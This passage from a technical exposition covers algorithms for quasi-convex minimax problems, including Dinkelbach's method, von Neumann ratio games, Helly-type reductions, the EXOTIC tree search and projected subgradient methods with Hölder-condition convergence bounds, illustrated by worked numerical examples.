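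The transform also changes the mixed equilibria, because the expected squared payoff is not the square of the expected payoff. In the squared version of the square-root game, the fair coin gives an expected payoff of 1 for every x, so the value is 1 and x = 0 is optimal. In the original game with mixing, the value is √2/2, whose square is 1/2, and x = 0 is not optimal.

### Level sets and Dinkelbach's method

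Bisection minimises φ by repeatedly testing whether its minimum is at most a given t, which is true exactly when some x satisfies f(x, y) ≤ t for every y. Each test is a convex feasibility problem, the search for a common point of convex sets, and if it succeeds, it also gives an x with φ(x) ≤ t. The search starts with an interval that contains the minimum, and each test halves it, so ten tests shorten it about a thousandfold.

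This makes the inner maximisation easier when the payoff is a ratio a(x, y)/b(x, y) with a positive denominator. The ratio is at most t for every y exactly when

max over y of [a(x, y) − t·b(x, y)] ≤ 0,

and this condition has no denominator. If a − tb is concave in y, checking a given x is a convex problem. If a − tb is also convex in x, so is the search for x. The sign of t can matter here. When a is convex and b is concave in x, a − tb is certain to be convex only for t ≥ 0, unless b is affine.

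Dinkelbach's method, from 1967, chooses the values of t more efficiently than bisection. For a single ratio a(x)/b(x), define

F(t) = min over x of [a(x) − t·b(x)].

F decreases as t grows, and it is 0 exactly when t is the minimum of the ratio. The method sets t to the ratio at some starting point, then repeatedly finds an x that minimises a − tb and resets t to the ratio at that x.

Chen, Zheng and Xia (2025), in *Accelerated Dinkelbach Method*, interpret the procedure as Newton's method. For each fixed x, a(x) − t·b(x) is a straight line in t with slope −b(x), and F is the lower envelope of these lines. The line for the current x touches the graph of F at the current t and crosses zero at a(x)/b(x), which is the next t. The values of t therefore decrease towards the minimum and converge superlinearly, meaning that the ratio of each error to the previous one tends to 0. If F is twice continuously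 differentiable, the convergence is quadratic, and near the end each step roughly doubles the number of correct digits.

Dinkelbach's values of t are all upper bounds on the minimum. A 1991 variant adds lower bounds by finding where the straight line through two points on the graph of F, one on each side of the root, crosses zero. Chen and colleagues noticed that computing F at the lower bound also produces an x at which the ratio is another upper bound. Keeping the smaller of the two upper bounds requires no extra minimisation and, for twice continuously differentiable F, raises the convergence of the lower bounds from superlinear to cubic. Their second method solves one subproblem per step and, if F is smooth enough, reaches an average convergence order of at least √5 ≈ 2.24.

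These rates count steps, and each step requires finding a global minimum of a − tb. Pang and Peng conclude that in practice the numerator has to be convex and nonnegative and the denominator concave. *Globally Optimal Solutions to a Class of Fractional Optimization Problems* (2023) proposes a proximal gradient method, a form of gradient descent for partly nonsmooth functions, that avoids this subproblem. It converges to a critical point, which is a global optimum if the starting point satisfies a condition the user can check.

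In a game, the objective is the largest of several ratios aᵢ(x)/bᵢ(x) instead of a single ratio. At each step, the generalised Dinkelbach method finds an x that minimises the largest of the differences aᵢ(x) − t·bᵢ(x), then sets t to the largest ratio at that x. *Energy-Efficient Power Control* (2015) describes a version for wireless networks that maximises the smallest ratio. With suitable convexity, each step is a convex problem, but convergence is only linear, meaning each step reduces the error by a roughly constant factor.

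### Ratio games

In von Neumann's ratio game, the payoff is (x·Ry)/(x·Sy), where x and y are probability vectors. Assume that every entry of S is positive. For a fixed x, the payoff is a ratio of linear functions of y, so its maximum is at a corner, which here means a single column:

φ(x) = max over j of (x·Rⱼ)/(x·Sⱼ),

where Rⱼ and Sⱼ are the jth columns of R and S. An exact best response therefore takes two products of a vector with a matrix and one division per column. The players' probabilities enter the numerator and the denominator separately, so the payoff is not an average of ratios. It remains quasi-convex in x and quasi-concave in y, and Sion's theorem guarantees a saddle point.

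Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, interpret the ratio as the expected total payment in a game played in rounds. In each round the players draw actions i and j from x and y, the minimiser pays Rᵢⱼ, and the game stops with probability Sᵢⱼ. The expected payment per round is x·Ry and the expected number of rounds is 1/(x·Sy), so the expected total is the ratio. Dividing R and S by the same number leaves the payoff unchanged, so S can always be scaled to make its entries valid probabilities. The paper uses this game as an example in which the Minty condition, a common assumption for methods that update both players at once, can fail.

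The level-set method turns the ratio game into a family of ordinary matrix games. A strategy x of the minimiser satisfies φ(x) ≤ t exactly when x·(R − tS)y ≤ 0 for every y, which means that x keeps the payoff of the matrix game R − tS at or below 0. The corresponding statement is true for the maximiser, so v is the t at which this matrix game has value 0. Only one t has this property, because raising t by δ > 0 lowers every entry of R − tS, and therefore the value of the game, by at least δ times the smallest entry of S.

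*A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (Attia and Oliu-Barton, 2018) uses the same step for stochastic games, in which the players' actions also move the game from one state to another. If each player uses a fixed mixture of actions in every state, the discounted payoff is a ratio of two determinants. Subtracting z times the denominator from the numerator gives a matrix game whose value is 0 only when z is the discounted value of the stochastic game. With rewards between 0 and 1, bisection finds this z to within 2⁻ʳ in r steps, each of which uses linear programming to find the sign of one matrix game's value. For a single state, the total running time is polynomial in the size of the matrix. With more states, the matrix has a row or column for every way of assigning one action to each state, so its size grows exponentially with the number of states.

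For a numerical example, take

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R, row 1 | 2 | 0 |
| R, row 2 | 0 | 1 |
| S, row 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S, row 2 | 1 | 2 |

and let p be the first entry of x. The first column gives the ratio 2p and the second gives (1 − p)/(2 − p), so

φ(p) = max{2p, (1 − p)/(2 − p)}.

The first ratio increases with p and the second decreases, so the minimum is where they cross. Setting them equal gives 2p² − 5p + 1 = 0, and the root between 0 and 1 is p = (5 − √17)/4 ≈ 0.219. The value is v = 2p = (5 − √17)/2 ≈ 0.438. Since both matrices are symmetric, the maximiser and minimiser have the same optimal strategy, x* = y* ≈ (0.219, 0.781). The function φ is quasi-convex but not convex, because (1 − p)/(2 − p) curves downwards.

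The matrix game R − tS has rows (2 − t, −t) and (−t, 1 − 2t). For t between 0 and 1 its value is (t² − 5t + 2)/(3 − t), which is 0 at t = (5 − √17)/2, matching the direct calculation. Bisection can start from the interval [0, 1/2], since no payoff is negative and φ(0) = 1/2. The value of the matrix game is positive at t = 1/4, 3/8 and 7/16, so after three steps v lies between 0.4375 and 0.5.

The generalised Dinkelbach method can also start at p = 0 with t = 1/2. The minimiser's optimal strategy in R − S/2 has p = 1/5, where φ = 4/9 ≈ 0.4444. The next two steps give 0.4390 and 0.4385. Convergence is linear here because the update divides by the larger of the two columns' denominators, about 1.78 near the solution, while the slope of the matrix game's value as a function of t depends on an average of the denominators, about 1.61. Each step therefore removes only about 1.61/1.78 ≈ 90 per cent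 of the error.

Newton's method uses the correct slope. It sets the next t to the payoff at (x, y), where x and y are the players' optimal strategies in the current matrix game. Starting from t = 1/2, it gives 0.4390 after one step and is within a ten-millionth of v after two. However, the new t need not be an upper bound on v.

A matrix game with rational entries has a rational value, but a ratio game with rational entries may not, as the square root in the example shows. Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *Values of Absorbing Recursive Games Express All Real Algebraic Numbers*, proved that every real algebraic number of degree m is the solution of the equation "the value of R − tS is 0" for some rational m × m matrices R and S, with S positive. (The degree of an algebraic number is the lowest degree of any nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients that has it as a root.) A single linear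 program with rational data therefore cannot compute v in general. Asadi and Chatterjee also explain the advantage of this equation over setting a determinant to 0, which is that it has only the correct root. In the example, the determinant of R − tS is t² − 5t + 2, which has a second root at about 4.56, although no payoff in the game exceeds 2.

### How many of the maximiser's choices matter

Only a few of the maximiser's choices determine the minimum of φ, even in a ratio game with thousands of columns or a game with a continuum of choices. This follows from Helly's theorem. In the form that *Optimal Point Placement for Mesh Smoothing* uses, if a family of compact convex sets in d dimensions has no common point, then some d + 1 of the sets have no common point. On a line, for example, a family of closed bounded intervals with no common point contains two that are disjoint.

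Suppose X is compact and has dimension d, and every payoff f(·, y) is quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous. For any t below the minimum of φ, the sets {x : f(x, y) ≤ t}, one for each y, are compact and convex and have no common point. By Helly's theorem, some d + 1 of these sets, given by y₁, …, y_{d+1}, have no common point, so every x satisfies f(x, yᵢ) > t for at least one i.

If the maximiser has finitely many choices, there are finitely many lists of d + 1 choices, so one list must work for values of t arbitrarily close to the minimum of φ. Against this list alone, the minimiser's lowest worst-case value of f is the same as in the full game. If Y is compact and f is continuous, taking a limit of such lists gives the same result. For a ratio game in which the minimiser has m actions, X has dimension m − 1, so some m columns determine v, however many columns there are.

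The list determines the minimum of φ but may not determine where φ attains it. Eppstein's theorem gives a bound of 2d + 1 on the number of payoffs needed to determine both the minimum and a particular minimiser. The bound falls to d + 1 if each payoff has no flat regions and each of its sublevel sets lies in the interior of every higher one. Restricting some coordinates of x to integers can make the list much longer. For convex programs with d continuous variables and k integer ones, *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg* (2017) gives a bound of 2ᵏ(d + 1) − 1 on the number of constraints that determine the optimum.

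The number d + 1 also appears in the theorem by Bohnenblust and colleagues on optimal mixed strategies for payoffs convex in x. For quasi-convex payoffs, Helly's theorem still gives the points, but suitable probabilities may not exist, as in the game with payoffs x³ and −x.

Finding the right list is itself a search problem. Eppstein surveys randomised algorithms that generalise the simplex method for linear programs. These algorithms solve the problem for a small list of payoffs, check whether any other payoff is higher at the solution, and update the list if one is. For fixed d, the running time is proportional to the number of payoffs, but it can grow exponentially with d. Eppstein warns that the update may be hard to implement efficiently, and so turns to numerical methods that use only function values and gradients.

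### Searching over lists of replies

Maheshwari, Pimpalkhare and Chatterjee (2025), in *EXOTIC*, use a related reformulation for payoffs that are convex in x but need not be concave in y. If X has dimension d, Y is compact and f is continuous and grows without bound as x moves off to infinity, they prove that

min over x of max over y of f(x, y) = max over y₁, …, y_{d+1} of [min over x of maxᵢ f(x, yᵢ)].

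On the right-hand side, the maximiser moves first by committing to a list of d + 1 replies, and can use the best of them once x is known. The proof uses a theorem about convex programs with infinitely many constraints. The Helly argument shows that the identity also holds for continuous quasi-convex payoffs on a compact X.

If f is also concave in y, the identity implies Sion's equality. By convex duality, there are weights for the d + 1 replies yᵢ such that the weighted average of their payoffs is at least the min-max value against every x. By concavity, the single reply obtained by averaging the yᵢ with the same weights has a payoff at least as high.

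For convex payoffs, the minimisation on the right-hand side is a convex problem. The difficult part is now the outer maximisation, which may have many peaks and has d + 1 times as many dimensions as Y. The algorithm EXOTIC handles it with a tree search that divides the space of lists into cells, picks a representative list in each cell, and runs a convex solver for a limited number of iterations to estimate the inner minimum. At each depth of the tree, it splits the cells with the highest estimates and runs the solver longer on the most promising ones. A solver that stops early overestimates the minimum, so EXOTIC runs it longer on a few final candidates before returning an answer.

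The guarantee depends on how many cells contain nearly optimal lists. Maheshwari and colleagues measure this by the near-optimality dimension D, which can be far smaller than the dimension of the space of lists. If the inner solver is a projected subgradient method, whose error after s iterations is proportional to 1/√s, EXOTIC's error after a total of n solver iterations is of order n^(−1/(D + 2)), apart from logarithmic factors. If the solver converges linearly, the exponent improves to −1/D. These bounds require that the inner minimum does not fall too quickly as the list moves away from an optimal one. This holds, for example, if the payoff is Lipschitz in y (its rate of change is bounded) and the cells shrink geometrically.

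The main test problem has the payoff −(Σy)³ + (Σx)(Σy), where Σx and Σy are the sums of the entries of x and y, and each entry of y lies in [−1, 1]. If y has m entries, the minimax value is m³/4. Maheshwari and colleagues compared EXOTIC with gradient descent-ascent, in which both players follow their gradients at the same time, and with alternating gradient projection, in which they take turns. Both gradient methods failed in tests with one variable per player and 125 random starts. Descent-ascent usually ended at (1, 1), and the alternating method often stopped at (0, 0), where both gradients vanish. EXOTIC found the optimum at x = 3/4. Its error was 0.03 per cent after about 90 seconds with five variables per player, and 2.5 per cent after 40 minutes with twenty.

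This comparison does not show that the problem needs a tree search. With one variable per player and x ≥ 0, the best response is either y = −1 or y = √(x/3), so comparing the payoffs at these two points gives φ(x) exactly. The function φ is convex, and its minimum is where the two payoffs are equal. The gradient methods failed because they searched for y locally. On three standard test problems from the SIPAMPL database, which are more informative, EXOTIC came within about 10⁻⁴ of the best known values, while the gradient methods either did not converge or ended far from the optimum.

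An optimal list gives the value of the game but may give the wrong x. Maheshwari and colleagues illustrate this with the payoff xy, with x and y in [0, 1]. The list in which both replies are 0 is optimal, and every x minimises the payoff against it, but only x = 0 minimises φ. They prove that x is correct if φ(x) equals the largest payoff at x among the replies on the list. Checking this requires computing one global best response to x, which the reformulation was meant to avoid.

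Their last experiment is a game with three players who each have two actions. The aim is to find player 1's security value, the lowest expected cost this player can guarantee when the other two act against them. EXOTIC returns the probabilities 0.28 and 0.72 and a cost of 1.672. Maheshwari and colleagues say they know of no earlier method that computes such values exactly for three or more players.

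But the corner method does so here. The expected cost is linear in each opponent's mixed strategy when the other strategies are fixed, so we can replace each opponent's mixture in turn with some pure action without lowering the cost. This leaves only four pairs of pure actions to check. If player 1 plays the first action with probability p, the two pairs that matter cost 1.5 + 0.6p and 1.7 − 0.1p. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, which happens at p = 2/7 and gives a cost of about 1.671. For any number of players, the same argument gives a linear program with one constraint for each combination of the opponents' pure actions. The game's cost table already has at least one entry for each combination, so the program is no larger than the description of the game.

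## The subgradient iteration and the conditions for its convergence

Once best responses and quasi-subgradients are available, the only thing left to decide is how far to move. The algorithm starts at any x₁ in X and repeats four steps for k = 1, 2, 3, …

1. Find a best response y_k to x_k, which gives φ(x_k) = f(x_k, y_k).
2. Find a nonzero quasi-subgradient of f(·, y_k) at x_k and divide it by its length to get g_k.
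3. Move to x_k − v_k g_k, where v_k > 0 is the step length, and project back onto X, so that x_{k+1} is the point of X nearest to x_k − v_k g_k.
4. Keep the point with the lowest φ found so far.

The v without a subscript is still the minimum of φ, which is the game's value if one exists. The projection takes little computation for common strategy sets. For probability vectors, it subtracts the same constant from every entry and replaces negative results with 0, with the constant chosen so that the entries sum to 1.

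*Convergence and efficiency of subgradient methods for quasiconvex minimization* (Kiwiel, 2001) analyses this method for general quasi-convex functions. *Optimal Diagonal Preconditioning Beyond Worst-Case Conditioning* (Ghadimi, Jung and colleagues, 2025) is a recent application to numerical linear algebra. It rescales a linear system to reduce the condition number, the ratio of the matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, because a large condition number slows down iterative solvers. In the corresponding game, the minimiser picks the scaling weights and the maximiser picks two unit vectors, one for the ratio's numerator and one for its denominator. The payoff is a ratio of linear functions of the weights when the vectors are fixed, and the maximiser's best response to any choice of weights is a pair of eigenvectors. The paper reports that its subgradient approach is often over 100 times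 faster than earlier methods based on semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices.

### Why the direction has length 1, and why φ can rise

The length of a quasi-subgradient is arbitrary, so the method uses only its direction and moves a distance set by v_k. This also avoids the slowdown of plain gradient descent on x³.

The method therefore uses only the sublevel sets of the payoffs. If h is an increasing function and the step lengths are fixed in advance, the method produces the same sequence of points for the games with payoffs f and h(f).

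A subgradient step can increase φ, however short it is. Suppose the minimiser picks (x₁, x₂) in the plane and the maximiser picks one of the four payoffs ±x₁ ± 3x₂. Then φ = |x₁| + 3|x₂|, with its minimum at the origin. At (1, 0) the payoff x₁ + 3x₂ is a best response, with gradient (1, 3). Moving against this gradient leads to (1 − s, −3s), which increases φ from 1 to 1 + 8s for 0 < s ≤ 1. But the squared distance to the origin, 1 − 2s + 10s², is below its starting value of 1 when 0 < s < 1/5. The convergence proofs therefore measure progress by the distance to a minimiser instead of by φ.

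### The basic inequality

Let x* be a minimiser of φ. Projecting onto a convex set never increases the distance to a point of that set, so

‖x_{k+1} − x*‖² ≤ ‖x_k − v_k g_k − x*‖² = ‖x_k − x*‖² − 2v_k g_k·(x_k − x*) + v_k².

The definition of a quasi-subgradient gives only g_k·(x_k − x*) ≥ 0, which is too weak to guarantee progress. For a convex function, the subgradient inequality would supply the missing bound. A quasi-convex function needs a separate assumption, the Hölder condition of order p:

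φ(z) − v ≤ L·dist(z, X*)^p for every z in the whole space,

where X* is the set of minimisers, L > 0 and 0 < p ≤ 1. For p = 1, the function rises above its minimum at most in proportion to the distance. The function √|x| satisfies the condition with p = 1/2 and L = 1, but not with p = 1, since it is infinitely steep at 0.

In a game, one can check the Hölder condition for each payoff separately. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Abstract convergence theorem for quasi-convex optimization problems with applications*, note that a maximum of finitely many functions satisfies a Hölder condition if all of them do, with the same L and p. The same is true for any set of payoffs, finite or infinite, as long as every z has a best response. If y is a best response to z, then φ(z) − φ(x*) ≤ f(z, y) − f(x*, y), so a bound on the right side that holds for every y also bounds the left side.

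The condition places a ball around x* inside the set of points that are strictly better than x_k. Define

r_k = ((φ(x_k) − v)/L)^(1/p).

Any z at distance less than r_k from x* satisfies φ(z) ≤ v + L‖z − x*‖^p < φ(x_k). In particular, x* + t·g_k is strictly better than x_k for every t with 0 ≤ t < r_k. By the definition of a quasi-subgradient, g_k·(x* + t·g_k − x_k) ≤ 0, and since g_k has length 1, this rearranges to g_k·(x_k − x*) ≥ t. Letting t approach r_k gives

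g_k·(x_k − x*) ≥ r_k.

Substituting this into the first inequality gives the basic inequality,

‖x_{k+1} − x*‖² ≤ ‖x_k − x*‖² − 2v_k r_k + v_k².

The squared distance falls by at least 2v_k r_k − v_k², which is positive when the step is shorter than 2r_k. Kiwiel's analysis assumes upper semicontinuity. Hu, Yang and Sim (2015), in *Inexact Subgradient Methods for Quasi-Convex Optimization Problems*, assume the Hölder condition instead and show by example that neither assumption implies the other.

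### Three rules for the step length

The simplest rule is a constant step, v_k = s. If φ(x_k) stayed above v + L(s/2)^p by some fixed margin, r_k would exceed s/2 by a fixed margin and the squared distance would fall by a fixed amount at every iteration. The squared distance cannot be negative, so φ(x_k) must eventually come arbitrarily close to v + L(s/2)^p or fall below it. After that, the iterates may keep oscillating around the minimum.

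A diminishing step removes the remaining error. The step lengths must tend to 0, so that v_k² becomes negligible next to 2v_k r_k, but their sum must be infinite, because otherwise the total distance the method can move is finite and may be too short to reach the minimum. The lower limit of φ(x_k) is then v, so the values along some subsequence tend to the minimum. Under an extra assumption that bounds the sublevel sets, Yu and colleagues prove that φ(x_k) tends to v along the whole sequence and that the distance from x_k to X* tends to 0. Their argument also works when X is compact. Kiwiel shows that, under mild regularity conditions, the points x_k converge to a single minimiser if the sum of v_k² is finite, as it is for v_k = c/k.

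The third rule is dynamic. It sets

v_k = λr_k = λ((φ(x_k) − v)/L)^(1/p), with λ between 0 and 2.

The squared distance then falls by at least λ(2 − λ)r_k² at every step. This guaranteed decrease is largest for λ = 1, where the step minimises the right-hand side of the basic inequality. The distance to every minimiser falls until the method reaches a minimiser, and Yu and colleagues show that the sequence converges to a minimiser.

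The dynamic rule is the most efficient on paper, but it uses L, p and v, and in a game v is usually what one wants to compute. Suppose the rule is run with λ = 1 and a guess t in place of v. If t is above v, the method works towards a point with φ ≤ t and can stop there. If t is below v, the steps are too long. The basic inequality still guarantees progress while v_k < 2r_k, which is equivalent to

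φ(x_k) − v > (v − t)/(2^p − 1).

For p = 1 the method therefore comes within v − t of the minimum, or arbitrarily close to that distance, where v − t is the error in the guess. For p = 1/2 the distance is about 2.4 times that error. The payoff that any strategy of the maximiser guarantees is at most v, so it can serve as a guess of the second kind.

### Counting iterations

Let R be the distance from x₁ to the nearest minimiser, and suppose the dynamic rule with λ = 1 has run for K steps without finding a point with φ ≤ v + η. Then every r_k exceeds (η/L)^(1/p), so the squared distance has fallen by more than K(η/L)^(2/p). Since it started at R² and cannot become negative, K is less than R²(L/η)^(2/p). The method therefore reaches accuracy η within

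K = R²(L/η)^(2/p)

steps, rounded up. Hu and colleagues prove this bound with an extra factor of 1/(λ(2 − λ)) for other constant values of λ. A constant step of (η/L)^(1/p) gives the same count, because 2v_k r_k − v_k² is then at least v_k² as long as the accuracy is worse than η. This version needs L and p but not v.

| Accuracy η, with R = L = 1 | Steps for p = 1 | Steps for p = 1/2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
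| 0.1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 |

The step counts in the last column are so large because the accuracy requirement is stricter there. For √|x|, an accuracy of 0.01 means a distance of at most 0.0001 from the minimum. If we square the payoffs, the function becomes |x|, with p = 1 and L = 1, and the same requirement becomes an accuracy of 0.0001, for which the formula again gives 10⁸ steps. As noted above, a method with prescribed steps follows the same path in both cases. The method controls the radius r_k, which falls in proportion to 1/√K, and L and p only convert this radius into a payoff.

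The rule v_k = c/√k requires neither η nor v in advance. Hu and colleagues find that the exponent 1/2 gives the best rate among steps of the form ck^(−s) with s between 0 and 1. If X has diameter D and c = D, adding up the basic inequality over the second half of K steps (for even K) gives

2·(smallest r_k)·(sum of v_k) ≤ D² + (sum of v_k²).

The sum of the v_k is at least D√K/2 and the sum of their squares is at most D² ln 2, so the smallest r_k is at most 1.7D/√K. This takes slightly under three times as many steps as the formula above gives with D in place of R.

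For bounded sets and suitable steps, Kiwiel proves an iteration count of order 1/η², which he describes as optimal in the sense of Nemirovskii. Optimal here means that no method using only function values and subgradients at the points it visits can guarantee a better order when the dimension may be arbitrarily large.

All these counts guarantee only that at least one of the first K points is good, and the last point may be much worse. The fourth step of the algorithm therefore keeps track of the best point found so far. This requires no extra evaluations of φ, because each best response already gives φ(x_k).

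The same argument applies to variants of the method. The conditional subgradient method adds a vector normal to X when x_k is on the boundary, to reduce zigzagging and speed up convergence in practice. But its basic inequality has 4v_k² in place of v_k², so the bound on the number of steps with the dynamic rule is four times as large. Yu and colleagues replace the normal vector, which can take a lot of computation to find, with a perturbation based on the previous direction. In their tests on a production-efficiency problem, whose objective is a ratio of output to cost, this version converged faster than the standard method when the parameter was chosen suitably.

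### Payoffs defined only on a simplex

The Hölder condition applies to the whole space, but a strategy set X such as the simplex of probability vectors has a lower dimension. Checking the condition only on X can give an L that is far too small. Hu, Yang and Sim show this with the example φ(x₁, x₂) = max{x₁, 0} + 100|x₂|, where X is the segment from (−1, 0) to (1, 0). On X, the function equals max{x₁, 0}, so L = 1 seems sufficient.

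At (1, 0) the vector (1, 100) is a quasi-subgradient. A step of length 1/2 in the opposite direction goes almost straight out of X, and the projection undoes nearly all of it, so the iterate moves only 0.005 towards the minimisers. With L = 1 the basic inequality would guarantee a point with φ ≤ 1/2 within four steps, but after four steps φ is still 0.98. The correct value of L for the plane is about 100. Hu, Yang and Sim also add an error of length 0.01 to the direction, which cancels the remaining progress, so the method never leaves (1, 0).

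We can fix this by removing the part of the quasi-subgradient that points out of the plane containing X before dividing by the length. For a simplex, this means subtracting the average entry from every entry. This doesn't change g·(z − x) for any z in the plane, so the new vector is still a quasi-subgradient there, and the analysis can use the plane instead of the whole space. In the ratio game, the new vector is zero only if all entries of g = Ry − αSy are equal. Since g·x = 0, they must then all be 0. The payoff against y is then α for every point in X, and since y is a best response to x, (x, y) is a saddle point.

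A second difficulty is that a ratio is undefined where its denominator is 0, which happens at some distance from the simplex. The proof uses only a ball around x*, so a margin around X is enough. Suppose that the payoffs are defined and the quasi-subgradients valid at all points of the plane within distance ρ of X, that the Hölder condition holds there with constant L₀, and that φ exceeds v by at most M on X. Then the basic inequality holds with

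L = max{L₀, M/ρ^p},

because r_k is then at most ρ and the ball stays within the margin. *Fixed Point Quasiconvex Subgradient Method* uses a similar device: the 2018 paper takes the larger of two constants, one for points near x* and one for points far away, to extend the condition for a ratio from part of the space to all of it.

The same bound closes a small gap in the analysis by Ghadimi and colleagues. They verify that the condition number is Lipschitz on their compact set of weights, then apply a theorem that assumes the Hölder condition on the whole space, where the condition number is not defined. But the condition number is also Lipschitz on a slightly larger compact set, so their count of order 1/η² still holds with a larger constant.

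### Best responses with a fixed error

Suppose each response y_k is accurate to ε, so that the recorded payoff f_k = f(x_k, y_k) lies between φ(x_k) − ε and φ(x_k). The computed direction is then an ε-quasi-subgradient of φ. Hu and colleagues show that the error adds to the final accuracy and does not accumulate:

| Step rule | Level that φ(x_k) approaches or goes below |
| --- | --- |
| Constant, v_k = s | v + L(s/2)^p + ε |
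| Diminishing | v + ε |
| Dynamic | v + ε |

For the first two rules, this refers to the lower limit of φ(x_k). The iteration counts stay the same, with v + η + ε in place of v + η.

Their dynamic step is proportional to (φ(x_k) − v − ε)^(1/p), but an approximate response does not reveal φ(x_k). The recorded payoff f_k can be used instead because, by the earlier argument for approximate responses, every z with φ(z) < f_k lies on the correct side of the hyperplane. The basic inequality therefore holds with f_k in place of φ(x_k) in the definition of r_k, as long as f_k > v. After the usual number of steps, the lowest recorded payoff is at most v + η, and the point where it occurred has φ ≤ v + η + ε. The user needs to know ε only to state how accurate the answer is.

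Unlike the error ε, an error in the direction itself matters more on a larger strategy set. Hu, Yang and Sim add a noise vector of length at most ν to each unit vector g_k. If X has diameter D and the steps diminish, the method approaches v + L(νD)^p + ε. With L = D = 1 and ν = 0.01, the noise term L(νD)^p is 0.01 for p = 1 and 0.1 for p = 1/2.

### A run on the ratio game

In the numerical ratio game, let u be the probability that the minimiser gives to the first row (previously called p). Then φ = max{2u, (1 − u)/(2 − u)}, which has its minimum v ≈ 0.4384 at u ≈ 0.2192. Since u is one-dimensional, the quasi-subgradient of length 1 is 1 when the first column is the best response and −1 when the second is, so the method subtracts v_k from u in the first case and adds it in the second. The table shows a run from u = 1 with v_k = 1/(2√k).

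| k | u | Best column | φ | v_k | Lowest φ so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0000 | 1 | 2.0000 | 0.5000 | 2.0000 |
| 2 | 0.5000 | 1 | 1.0000 | 0.3536 | 1.0000 |
| 3 | 0.1464 | 2 | 0.4605 | 0.2887 | 0.4605 |
| 4 | 0.4351 | 1 | 0.8702 | 0.2500 | 0.4605 |
| 5 | 0.1851 | 2 | 0.4490 | 0.2236 | 0.4490 |
| 6 | 0.4087 | 1 | 0.8175 | 0.2041 | 0.4490 |
| 7 | 0.2046 | 2 | 0.4430 | 0.1890 | 0.4430 |
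| 8 | 0.3936 | 1 | 0.7872 | 0.1768 | 0.4430 |
| 9 | 0.2168 | 2 | 0.4392 | 0.1667 | 0.4392 |
| 10 | 0.3835 | 1 | 0.7670 | 0.1581 | 0.4392 |
| 11 | 0.2254 | 1 | 0.4507 | 0.1508 | 0.4392 |
| 12 | 0.0746 | 2 | 0.4806 | 0.1443 | 0.4392 |
| 13 | 0.2189 | 2 | 0.4385 | 0.1387 | 0.4385 |

The thirteenth point is within 0.0001 of the minimum, but the next step overshoots to u ≈ 0.358, where φ is about 0.715. The last point is therefore much worse after fourteen steps than after three. The distance to the minimiser can also grow, as it does from 0.073 at k = 3 to 0.216 at k = 4. That step is far longer than twice the radius r₃, which is about 0.011.

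The Hölder condition holds here with p = 1 and L = 2, the slope of the steeper branch. For an accuracy of 0.01 from a starting distance of 0.78, the bound for the dynamic rule is about 24,000 steps, while the run above reaches that accuracy at its seventh point. The bound also has to hold for games in many dimensions, where a quasi-subgradient can be almost perpendicular to the direction of the minimum. In one dimension it always points directly away from the minimum, so a step can only be too long or too short.

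With the exact v and λ = 1, the dynamic rule reaches the minimiser in one step from u = 1, because φ − v is exactly twice the distance to it there. From u = 0, φ rises much more slowly with distance, so each step covers only 14 to 16 per cent of the remaining distance, and the method needs twelve steps to come within 0.01 of the minimiser. The single constant L has to suit the steepest part of φ, which makes the steps short everywhere else.

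### Newer rates and adaptive steps

Recent work has mostly tried to use the length of the subgradient again. Khachatryan and Lara (2026), in *Subgradient and Stochastic Finite-Difference Methods for Constrained Strongly Quasiconvex Optimization*, study projected steps along Clarke subgradients without dividing by their length. (At a kink, the Clarke subgradients are the limits of nearby gradients and their weighted averages.) With step factors 1/√k, they prove that the best of T points has an error of at most

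L(D² + 2C²)/(2γ√T),

where D is the diameter of X, C bounds the lengths of the subgradients from above, γ > 0 bounds them from below and L is a Lipschitz constant. They also assume that the function is regular, meaning that its ordinary directional derivatives agree with Clarke's. This is true of φ if, for example, Y is compact and the payoffs have gradients in x that vary continuously with x and y.

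The order is the same as for the normalised method with p = 1, but the guarantee also depends on the new constant γ. On [−1, 1], x³ has γ = 0, and the method stays at 0 if it starts there. As stated, the assumption also excludes every game with a minimiser in the interior of X, since 0 is always a Clarke subgradient at such a point. The proof uses the lower bound only at the points the method visits, so the bound only needs to hold outside the set of minimisers. Under this weaker assumption, the ratio game has γ = 1/4, C = 2 and an error bound of 36/√T. The normalised method with v_k = 1/√k has a bound of about 3.4/√T, so it guarantees the same error in roughly a hundredth of the steps.

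Khachatryan and Lara also analyse an adaptive rule named after Polyak, in which the step has length λ(φ(x_k) − v)/‖g‖ for an unnormalised subgradient g. Their proof requires λ < 2γ/L. Since ‖g‖ is at least γ, the step is always shorter than 2(φ(x_k) − v)/L, which is also the upper limit of the dynamic rule for p = 1. Polyak's rule therefore does not allow longer steps than the dynamic rule, and it still needs v or an estimate of it. Faster convergence rates are possible if φ is strongly quasi-convex, which is a stronger assumption about its curvature.

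For convex functions, step rules now depend much less on such constants. *Distance-Certified Polyak-type Stepsizes for Subgradient Methods under Hölder Growth* (2026) chooses each step to minimise an upper bound on the squared distance to the solutions. The dynamic rule with λ = 1 does the same, but the newer rule uses the current gap in value and the subgradient's length. *Optimal Parameter-Free First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization with Unknown Growth and Smoothness* (2026) goes further and needs neither the growth and smoothness constants nor a target accuracy. *Last-Iterate Convergence Rate of Normalized Gradient Descent under Hölder Smoothness* (2026) gives rates for the last point of normalised descent. All three papers assume convexity, so their results apply directly to a game only if its payoffs are convex in x or an increasing transform makes them so.

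*A Steepest Gradient Method with Nonmonotone Adaptive Step-sizes* (2025) treats a maximum of quasi-convex functions. Its method adjusts the step according to whether the maximum has fallen enough, so it needs no estimate of v. The method is guaranteed to converge to a stationary point, but for quasi-convex payoffs that point need not be a minimum. If the payoffs are pseudo-convex and the maximiser has finitely many options, every stationary point is a minimum. In the unconstrained case, some weighted average of the payoff gradients for the maximiser's best responses is zero at a stationary point x. If a point z had lower φ, it would give a strictly lower payoff against each of these responses. By pseudo-convexity, each gradient would then have a negative inner product with z − x, so their weighted average could not be zero.

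## Assumptions that change the speed of convergence

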